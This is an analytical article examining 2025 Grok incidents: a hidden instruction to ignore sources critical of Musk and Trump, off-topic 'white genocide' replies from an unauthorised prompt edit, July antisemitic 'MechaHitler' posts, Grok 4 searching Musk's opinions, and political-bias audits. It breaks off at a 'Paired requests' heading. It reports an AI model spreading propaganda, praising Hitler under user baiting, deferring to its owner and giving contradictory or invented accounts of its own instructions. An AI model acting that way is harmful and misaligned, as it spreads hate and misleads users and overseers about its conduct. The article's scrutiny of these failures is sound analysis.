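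Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users asked Grok, with its reasoning displayed, who the biggest spreader of misinformation was. The reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports reproducing this once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that an X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

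Grok can search the web and X before it answers, and the added line was an instruction to disregard any results that accused either man. In its reasoning, Grok seems to have overstated this as a ban on naming them, though the effect on this question was much the same. xAI didn't say when it added the line. If it was written for Grok 3, it was in place for less than a week, perhaps only a day or so.

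Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him as saying that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

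The wording of the instruction is well established, but the explanation for it depends on Babuschkin's word. His reference to OpenAI doesn't explain much, because Musk had long accused that company of building "woke AI", so its culture is an unlikely source for a rule protecting Musk and Trump. An employee who wanted to please Musk could have written the line without being told to.

### South Africa in unrelated replies

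On Monday 12 May, the Trump administration admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees. Trump said they faced genocide at home, which the South African government denies. On Wednesday, Grok started raising "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts.

Grok often answered the user's question, then brought up attacks on white farmers and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title uses a word for a white farmer. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes examples from Wired, including questions about proposed Medicaid cuts, the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max and the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer. Grok also raised the subject under a video of a kitten playing with water, as DiResta recounts in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, and in a reply about enterprise software reported by TechCentral.

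CNBC used several accounts and got replies similar to those in the screenshots, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X had directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process and violated its policies and "core values". xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

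xAI didn't publish the added text, name the person responsible or give a motive. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* notes that the company also didn't explain how the change got past review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it didn't say what happened to whoever made the change. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. xAI's statement implies this by promising tighter rules for employees, but doesn't say so outright.

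### Why the repetition points to an instruction

A political leaning also shows up on many topics, but as a slant in the answers to the questions asked. A model that leans right might give right-leaning answers about taxes, guns and immigration, but it wouldn't bring up guns when asked about taxes.

The reason is that a chatbot's answer depends on its trained weights and on all the text in its input. The probability of an answer can be written as:

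$$P_w(a \mid s, q)$$

Here a is the answer, w is the model's weights, s is the system prompt, and q is the user's question. An opinion about South Africa that the model learned in training is part of w. It affects the answer when q is about South Africa or a related topic, but is very unlikely to make the model mention farmers when q is about a baseball player's salary. The system prompt accompanies every question, so a badly written instruction in it can affect every answer.

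Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, made a similar argument in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). He said a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a story republished as The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied* (2025), that someone had apparently "hard-coded" the response. Chatbot answers usually vary a lot, she said, but these kept making nearly identical points.

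Irrelevant repetition can have other causes, though. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that xAI might have tuned the model too heavily on a few new examples, so that it applied them everywhere. Or the company might have amplified a concept inside the network. Anthropic did this publicly in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Both methods change the model itself, but neither is the same as the model learning an opinion in ordinary training.

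The timing makes the system prompt the more likely cause, because anyone with access can add a sentence and delete it the same day. There is also some experimental support. *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* (The News Minute, 2025) reports that independent researchers got similar responses by adding a short text before the user's request. The added text told the chatbot to treat the genocide claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". Such an instruction is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, and xAI confirmed in its statement that there was one.

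It is less clear which part of the product received the instruction. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected that it went to a separate program that searched the web and X and passed Grok a "Post Analysis". Grok had mentioned such an analysis in several replies. If he was right, Grok's own system prompt would have looked normal. xAI's statement refers only to the bot's "prompt", which better fits the simpler explanation that the instruction was in Grok's system prompt, but doesn't rule out Fraser's.

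### Musk's views and the missing author

Musk had publicly taken the same side as the instruction. SpaceDaily reports that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". He commented on the subject more often that week. On Thursday, before xAI had explained anything, he wrote on X that South Africa wouldn't license his satellite internet service, Starlink, "simply because I am not black". Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports that he also shared a documentary made by a South African white nationalist group.

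Many people concluded that Musk had ordered the change. He may have, but the evidence is circumstantial. Everyone at xAI could read Musk's posts, so an employee who agreed with him or hoped to impress him could have made the change without being told to. VentureBeat also raises the possibility that a disgruntled employee was making a statement or that an experiment went wrong. The result was clumsy enough to embarrass Musk, which makes a carefully planned campaign unlikely but is only weak evidence against a hasty order.

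The February incident strengthens the suspicion a little, since both changes favoured Musk's side. xAI knew the time of the May change almost to the minute, so it presumably has a log that also records the text and the account that made the edit. Publishing these details would show who made the change, though not necessarily whether somebody had asked them to.

### Grok's explanations of its own behaviour

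Reporters and users also asked Grok what had happened. Its explanations included the following:

- In a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., it volunteered that "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", as quoted by Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*.
- On Wednesday it told CNBC that it "appears" to have received an instruction, probably reflecting Musk's influence. On Thursday morning it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea.
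- It gave Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) a technical account in which a tuning update had given too much weight to the topic's "embeddings", the numbers that represent its meaning, and xAI had fixed the problem by rebalancing them.
- By late May it was blaming an unauthorised change to its system prompt, according to NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025).

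The third explanation is the most detailed and conflicts with xAI's own explanation. The fourth matches what xAI had said, but Grok could have found the company's statement online.

A chatbot can sometimes copy out its system prompt, because that text is part of its input. It can't look up who wrote the prompt or why, and it can't inspect its own training. Once xAI had removed the added text, nothing in Grok's input would have shown that it had existed, unless a search brought up news about it. Grok would then repeat what journalists and users had guessed. Its Wednesday answer to CNBC cited X posts and news reports as evidence, so what people shared as a confession was partly based on this speculation.

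Even when a chatbot appears to quote its instructions exactly, the quotation can mislead. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to print a supposedly "verbatim" instruction to accept the genocide narrative as real "even if the query is unrelated". Such an instruction would explain the off-topic replies, but Tufekci warned that Grok might have made it up. Fraser thought Grok had pieced the text together from the available evidence. In July, a later model, Grok 4 Heavy, also seemed to reveal its prompt. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching.

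Such text is more credible when Grok produces the same words in separate conversations, with search switched off, before anyone has published them. Confirmation from xAI is stronger evidence, but only the February line has it. The reply about Kennedy is the most persuasive of the May statements because the user hadn't asked about instructions. xAI's explanation supports the gist of that reply, but the exact wording of the instruction remains unknown.

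### Where Grok contradicted Musk

Grok often undermined the claim it was raising. 404 Media quotes a reply about the statistics of another baseball player, Gunnar Henderson, in which Grok went on to say that official data shows farm murders as part of broader crime and that mainstream analyses had found "no conclusive evidence of genocide". In another conversation, quoted by Landymore, it said the instruction conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers.

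The instruction seems to have changed Grok's subject much more than its conclusions. The model had probably learned the mainstream account in training or was finding it through search. However, some of the hedging may have come from the instruction. The text that Tufekci obtained also directed Grok to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, so if that text was genuine, phrases such as "highly debated" show little about the model.

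The February line is clearer evidence, because nobody would need to tell Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump if it wasn't already relying on them. Grok also disagreed with Musk on other subjects, including immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and vowed to change it after it said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016.

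All this counts against the idea that the model simply shared its owner's politics. But screenshots of a chatbot insulting its owner spread more easily than screenshots of it defending him. The Decoder noted in February that Grok's answers varied with the wording and with chance, and that it had also defended Musk and Trump. The contradictions alone can't show how far Grok leaned away from Musk's politics.

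### The published prompts

xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on each change (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*). The new openness almost caused a repeat of the incident. An outside programmer known as ExistentialEnso proposed adding a line that told Grok always to regard the claims of white genocide as true. An xAI engineer accepted it, and the company reversed the change before it reached X, according to NZCity. So within days of promising stricter review, xAI had let a stranger's political instruction through at least one stage of it.

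The ordinary instructions xAI published for Grok included one to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Around the time of the South Africa replies, Grok had also expressed doubt that the Nazis murdered six million Jews, saying that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts may have accidentally caused that doubt. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by removing the instruction and repeating the question.

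xAI still disclosed more than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits it with regularly releasing the full text of Grok's prompts, and lists no such transparency for the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts too, though incompletely.

Published prompts can't show changes made elsewhere in the product. In April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, even when asked in different ways. xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. Further tuning, a filter or different search results could explain Grok's new answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these controls too.

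The published record also depended on xAI updating it by hand. After finding a gap in the record that July, Willison recommended that it update automatically whenever the company changed a prompt.

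## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after its replies about South Africa, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, treated Jewish surnames as a sign of extremism and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character. Later that week xAI apologised and blamed old instructions that had reached the bot by accident, saying the underlying model was not the cause. This explanation was much more detailed than xAI's explanation in May, and its central claim is probably right. But xAI left out an instruction it had openly added about two days before the posts, and Musk soon described a problem in the model itself.

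### Musk's complaints and the new instructions

In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He also complained that it used sources such as Rolling Stone and the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to "retrain on that", as Read recounts in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*

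On 21 June Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found many false claims in the replies, including that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained Grok on any of the replies.

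Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Over the following weekend xAI added two instructions to the prompt it published on GitHub. Grok should treat opinions it found in the media as biased, and it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Most accounts date the change to Sunday 6 July, though Quiroz-Gutierrez says Monday 7 July.

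Users soon noticed a shift in Grok's answers. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended reforms like Project 2025, the foundation's plan for a Republican presidency. These were ordinary conservative opinions and roughly what Musk had been asking for. Lucas Hansen of CivAI attributed the shift to the new prompt.

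### What Grok posted

The worst posts began with a screenshot of a woman in a video. Grok identified her as "Cindy Steinberg", said she was celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's floods in Texas, and implied that her surname explained it. An X account using that name, apparently run by a troll, had called the dead children "future fascists". Michigan Public reports that the woman seems to have had no connection to the account, and that what looks like the same video had been on TikTok since 2021.

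When users asked about the surname, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jewish activists. Andrew Torba, who founded Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When the user asked why, Grok described round-ups and camps approvingly. Neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and it wrote violent rape stories for other users.

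Grok's posts contradicted each other throughout the incident. CBS News reports that Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified the woman, then went on making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok called its praise of Hitler "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism.

xAI says it switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, which is 6:13 p.m. Eastern. It deleted many of the posts and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt the same day. In a statement that evening it said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a new filter. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

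Users had noticed Grok's tirades in other languages. Michigan Public, citing Reuters, reports that Turkey blocked some access to Grok and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. These responses show how seriously the two governments took the posts, but they are not evidence about what caused the posts.

### xAI's account of the fault

xAI published its explanation in a thread on X in the night of 11 to 12 July. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the thread, gives the following sequence:

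1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated "a code path upstream of the @grok bot". This presumably means software that prepares the bot's input before the model writes a reply.
2. The update accidentally attached a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI no longer intended to use.
3. The instructions made Grok follow the posts it was answering too closely, including posts with extremist views.
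4. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.
5. It then deleted the instructions and tested the repaired system on the posts and threads that had caused the trouble.

xAI says it found the harmful lines through "ablations", experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem remains. It blamed three lines. One said that Grok should "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and told Grok not to repeat information already in the post.

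According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" and reinforce leanings users had already introduced, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". xAI didn't blame two other lines in the full set. One called Grok a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang for stating unpopular opinions without apology), and the other required it to mention any news or world event related to the post.

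The company called the fault "independent of the underlying language model". That phrase can mean two things, and they are easier to tell apart with the notation used for the May incident. A reply on X depends on the surrounding posts as well as on the prompt and the question:

$$P_w(a \mid s, t, q)$$

The new term, t, is the rest of the thread and anything Grok found by searching. According to xAI, the update changed the system prompt, s, but not the model's weights, w. The weights still determine which words are likely to follow a given prompt and thread, so the model must have contributed to the replies, though the fault may have been independent of the model in the sense that xAI hadn't altered it that night. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised by the posts, because companies initially train these models on unfiltered text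 from the internet.

Musk and xAI had themselves pointed to the model. In its statement of 8 July, xAI mentioned finding places "where training could be improved". PC Gamer reports that Musk at one point blamed "a system prompt regression". On 12 July he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler. In a post reproduced in Maginative (2025), he said that several hours of work on the system prompt hadn't solved the problem, because "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He promised that the next foundation model, the large network on which xAI builds its products, would be better.

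Musk may have been describing how hard it generally was to get the tone he wanted, not what caused the posts on 8 July. But if several hours of rewriting the prompt couldn't keep Grok away from both extremes, the prompt was not the only problem.

### Posts that nobody seemed to ask for

xAI's account implies that Grok picked up its antisemitism from the people it was talking to. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Grok normally replies on X only when somebody tags it, so "without prompting" here means that the user hadn't asked about Jews or Hitler. The remark about the Steinberg surname fits that description, because Grok made it before anyone asked what it meant.

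Grok could still have copied the remark from its context. Antisemites on X often reply to Jewish surnames with the phrase Grok used, and several users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts. If the phrase appeared in the thread or in Grok's search results, the instruction to reflect the tone of the post would explain why Grok repeated it. The instruction to mention related news may also explain why Grok connected an old video with the floods. But if the phrase appeared in neither, xAI's explanation fails for the most important post of the day. xAI says it simulated the original threads, so it could show which is true by publishing them.

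The later answers are easier to explain as copying, though not quite in the way xAI described. By the time a user asked about a historical figure, Grok had already posted antisemitic remarks, and people were quoting and discussing them. Users goaded Grok, but they were partly encouraging prejudice it had already expressed. An instruction to match the conversation would then have led Grok to match its own earlier posts.

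Grok does copy users' tone at other times. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million tweets from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for abuse. It flagged 366, or 0.09 percent of those replies, and three people read them all. Grok was rarely abusive unprompted. Users had usually asked it to play a character or been abusive themselves. In one exchange, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok gave a correct explanation full of swearing.

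That supports the idea that Grok tends to mirror people. The 0.09 percent is not a reliable measure of how often Grok is antisemitic, nor does it prove that the problem never returned. The period includes 8 July, yet the program classified none of the replies as an attack on an identity group. xAI had deleted many of the posts, so Migliarini and colleagues warn that their figure is a lower bound. Such programs are also better at detecting swearing than politely worded prejudice, and Grok's remark about the surname contained no swear words.

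A chatbot that mirrors its users can praise Hitler even if its developer has no political aim. Microsoft's chatbot Tay did so in 2016, within 24 hours of its release, after Twitter users baited it. Microsoft wasn't trying to build a politically incorrect chatbot, whereas Musk had said he was. That difference is more useful for judging what xAI wanted than for explaining what caused the posts.

### Two instructions about political correctness

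Most people outside xAI first blamed the public instruction of 6 July. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* argues that the two new lines in the published prompt probably contributed. In its apology, xAI blamed a different line, which is easy to confuse with the public wording. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, for example, attributes the public wording to the old instructions.

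| | Public instruction | Old instruction blamed by xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" |
| Condition | The claims must be "well substantiated" | None |
| When added | About 6 July, deliberately | 7 July, accidentally, according to xAI |
| Visible on GitHub | Yes | No |
| When removed | 8 July | After the investigation that began on 8 July |

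The old line is the more dangerous of the two as written, because it is about offending people and doesn't require evidence. It is also harder to verify, because Willison found it missing from xAI's published prompts.

The old instructions include almost the same line about distrusting mainstream authority and media that xAI had published in May, which supports the claim that xAI had used them before. But if Grok had once run on these instructions, it had presumably done so without praising Hitler to large numbers of people, so something else must have been different on 8 July.

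The public instruction, which told Grok that politically incorrect claims were acceptable, may have contributed to the posts. For most of the day, Grok seems to have had this instruction alongside others telling it to be engaging, match the tone of the thread and not worry about offence. Perhaps neither set would have produced the posts alone. xAI removed the public instruction on 8 July but didn't list it among the lines it blamed, or say whether its ablations had tested the two sets together.

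Later events are some evidence that the public prompt's line allowing politically incorrect claims wasn't enough by itself to cause the posts. On 11 July Willison found the same line in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI had released on 9 July, the day after removing the line from the bot. The prompt xAI published after the apology again allowed politically incorrect claims, provided they had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the permission remained after further changes on 15 July. By then Grok was back on X, where its posts called MechaHitler a "bug-induced nightmare".

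This was not a controlled experiment, because xAI had meanwhile added its hate-speech filter, changed the model, tightened its monitoring and told Grok to avoid engaging with users trying to provoke it. Any of these changes could have prevented a repeat.

The New York Times ran a more controlled test, applying xAI's successive published prompts to Grok through its programming interface. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results for a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The change in the published prompt therefore did change Grok's political answers. But the Times used ordinary survey questions, so its test can't show whether the same prompt would lead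 Grok to praise Hitler in a thread full of antisemites.

### Which claims outsiders can check

| xAI's claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| The bot went offline on the afternoon of 8 July | Yes. Reporters noticed text replies stopping that afternoon |
| The fault began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July | Partly. An antisemitic reply with an earlier date would count against it |
| The three lines can cause such replies | Partly. Anyone can give the lines to a Grok model, but not with xAI's own software, filters and search results |
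| The lines were added by accident | No. That would take xAI's internal records |
| The update did not change the model | No. xAI didn't publish the weights or say which version was running |
| No other Grok service was affected | Partly. People can test the app and the programming interface, but not as they were on 8 July |

The start time of the posts got too little attention. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* links antisemitic content to Grok's upgrade, which Musk had announced on 4 July. The accident of 7 July can't explain any antisemitic reply from the weekend before, but the public instruction or a change to the model could.

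It is also unclear which model was running. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, a day before its official release. Ringer said a proper repair would need retraining, and that until then xAI could only apply "Band-Aids" such as filters and prompt changes, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Wyatt Walls, the user who had posted the hidden instruction in February, also suspected the model was Grok 4. Walls had noticed Grok answering a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to be unusually focused on Musk too, according to Read.

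If they were right, xAI's explanation would be seriously incomplete, because a new model would have arrived at about the same time as the old instructions. But the evidence is thin. Both suspicions are inferences from Grok's behaviour, and Grok's statement that it was Grok 3 doesn't help decide between them. Its claim that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters", which CGMagazine's *Grok’s Offensive Outburst Sparks Outrage as xAI Attempts Quiet Cleanup* quotes from the New York Times, doesn't help either, because by that afternoon Grok could have found the same theory in many posts on X.

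The claim about other services fits only loosely with what is known. News reports describe replies on X, and the old instructions were about how to answer posts there. But conversations in the app aren't public, so people would have been much slower to notice the same fault there. The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's usual political instructions, and found it much more neutral, closer to ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that the public bot's slant came largely from its prompts, but the test doesn't show how the business version would have behaved in an antisemitic thread.

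### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first try by asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." In its displayed reasoning, Grok stated that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel".

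According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and US immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that, in one case, the model's reasoning included the statement "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

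Willison looked for an instruction from xAI telling Grok to consult Musk and didn't find one. Grok readily printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders". An instruction could have been hidden somewhere else, but Willison thought it more likely that Grok had inferred that Musk's views were relevant to a question about its own because he owned xAI, which had built it.

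Two observations support this. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok made several searches but none for Musk's views, and produced a long comparison of the arguments. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and then answered "Palestine". An instruction to follow Musk should have produced more consistent results, whereas a model looking for a way to answer a question about "you" might well search for either Musk's views or its own. Read also speculates that Grok's apparent identification with Musk helped cause the antisemitic posts, because Grok was imitating his politics and taking them too far. That would explain the first-person answer about Epstein, but xAI's three lines explain the rest more simply.

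xAI broadly confirmed Willison's interpretation. A comment in its revised prompt said that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July the company explained that when someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". The repair was a new line saying that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

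In this case the tendency was in the model, and xAI used the prompt to correct it temporarily. Only days earlier, xAI had insisted that the model had nothing to do with MechaHitler, but here it announced that it needed to fix the model itself. That announcement makes Grok 4's searches better evidence of a lasting tendency than the praise of Hitler was. The searches also recurred for different people and on several topics, without any known instruction to cause them. But a tendency to defer to one man isn't quite the same as a position on the left or right.

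The other fault xAI described on 15 July sometimes led Grok 4 to give its surname as "MechaHitler". Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it found a viral meme about the previous week's posts and sometimes took its answer from that.

xAI's fix was another instruction. When a question concerns Grok's own identity or preferences, it now read, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok should avoid searching. According to Willison (2025), xAI later added the words "even when asked". This fault needed neither the old instructions nor an antisemitic user. A screenshot of Grok giving its surname as Hitler would have looked like proof that the July fault had never gone away, when the actual cause was a search engine and an odd question.

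### Four explanations compared

The posts could have come from copied context, the wording of the instructions, recent retraining or a lasting leaning in the model. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the five questions help more with some than with others.

Chance alone can't explain the posts, because Grok produced antisemitic replies in many threads in a single day. But the same day, it also apologised for them and condemned Hitler. A model with a settled far-right outlook should have been more consistent. The replies better fit a bot that followed the mood of each conversation, which would be expected to praise Hitler under Torba's post and retract the praise when people complained.

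Besides antisemitic posts, Grok produced rape stories and tirades in several languages, which looks more like a general loss of restraint than a political programme. When the New York Times tested Grok with xAI's published prompt from 8 July, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, which no far-right chatbot would say. The test used the programming interface, without the old instructions that xAI says were affecting the bot on X. The result is therefore good evidence that the model had no general far-right leaning, but it is not evidence of what the bot would have said on X.

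The system prompt clearly mattered. Published prompts changed Grok's answers in the Times tests, and the old instructions that xAI described would plausibly make a bot copy the posts around it. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Read is more doubtful that a prompt alone could change a chatbot's personality so completely. Both may be right, since the thread supplied much of the material and the model had learned the rest in training.

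Retraining is the hardest explanation to assess. Musk had asked for training material 17 days before the posts, and much of what he received was false or bigoted. Read calls retraining expensive, but a small round of tuning needn't be, as the experiments on DeepSeek's refusals showed. However, no document or insider has confirmed that xAI used the replies, and Grok's other answers that week were mostly conventional. If xAI did retrain the model, the retraining could have made the old instructions more dangerous than when they were first used.

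Outsiders can't tell which of xAI's changes stopped the posts, because the company made several in about a week. It shut the bot down, deleted the old instructions, removed and then restored the public one, added a filter and released a new model. xAI's own ablations, which tested the instructions with individual lines removed, were the right experiment. If xAI published the threads, the replies and the results for each removed line, other researchers could judge whether three sentences were enough to cause the posts.

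The old instructions most likely made Grok copy and amplify what it found in antisemitic threads, using tropes it had already learned, and the public instruction may have made this worse. Retraining could have contributed, but the posts can be explained without it. The evidence about intent is clearer than the evidence about cause. Musk and xAI said openly that they wanted Grok to be less cautious about political correctness, and they restored that instruction within days of apologising. Nothing suggests that they wanted it to praise Hitler, especially in the week they were launching a new model.

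## Whether systematic tests bore out the viral incidents

By the summer of 2025, viral incidents had given ChatGPT and Gemini a left-wing reputation and Grok, after it called itself MechaHitler, a far-right one. Researchers, newspapers and chatbot companies have run audits, which put many political questions to a model and score all the answers by a fixed rule. Most audits find that chatbots lean left. Their results differ much more on which chatbot leans furthest, and in 2025 they contradicted Grok's reputation.

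Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Auditors mostly use multiple-choice quizzes, paired requests, public ratings, or scores for the arguments in longer answers, and the same model can look balanced in one kind of test and partisan in another.

### Multiple-choice quizzes

The simplest audits give a chatbot a questionnaire written for people. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three of them to six models. One was the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements each allow four degrees of agreement. They scored it like this:

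$$S = \frac{1}{62}\sum_{i=1}^{62} d_i\,a_i$$

Here a is the answer, scored from 2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, and d is the statement's political direction. d is 1 if agreeing is the right-wing position, −1 if agreeing is the left-wing position, and 0 for the six statements with no political content. All six models scored below zero, on the left-wing side, from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick.

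The test has 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones. A model that mildly agreed with everything would therefore score (36 − 20)/62, or about +0.26, and look slightly right-wing. This flaw can't explain the left-wing scores, because it pushes scores to the right.

Törnberg and Schimmel also used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, and compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is roughly how far one set of answers would have to move along the list of options to match another. For K ordered options it is:

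$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{party}}(k)\right|$$

F(k) is the share of answers at option k or earlier. Suppose a question has three options, and a model always picks the first. If Democrats split 60, 25 and 15 percent across the options and Republicans split 20, 30 and 50 percent, the model's distance is 0.275 from Democrats and 0.65 from Republicans. In the real data, every model was closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

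A quiz is easy to repeat exactly, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. The Decoder reports that The New York Times tested Grok's successive prompts with 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that by 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion. So xAI's changes did push Grok to the right that summer, though not on every issue.

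The main weakness of quizzes is that few people ask a chatbot to pick one of four lettered answers. Forcing a choice can produce an opinion that the chatbot wouldn't otherwise have given. Debevc and colleagues showed that wording also affects the scores. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Paul Röttger and colleagues that models answer differently when they can write freely. It also describes a 2026 study by Joel Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

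### Paired requests

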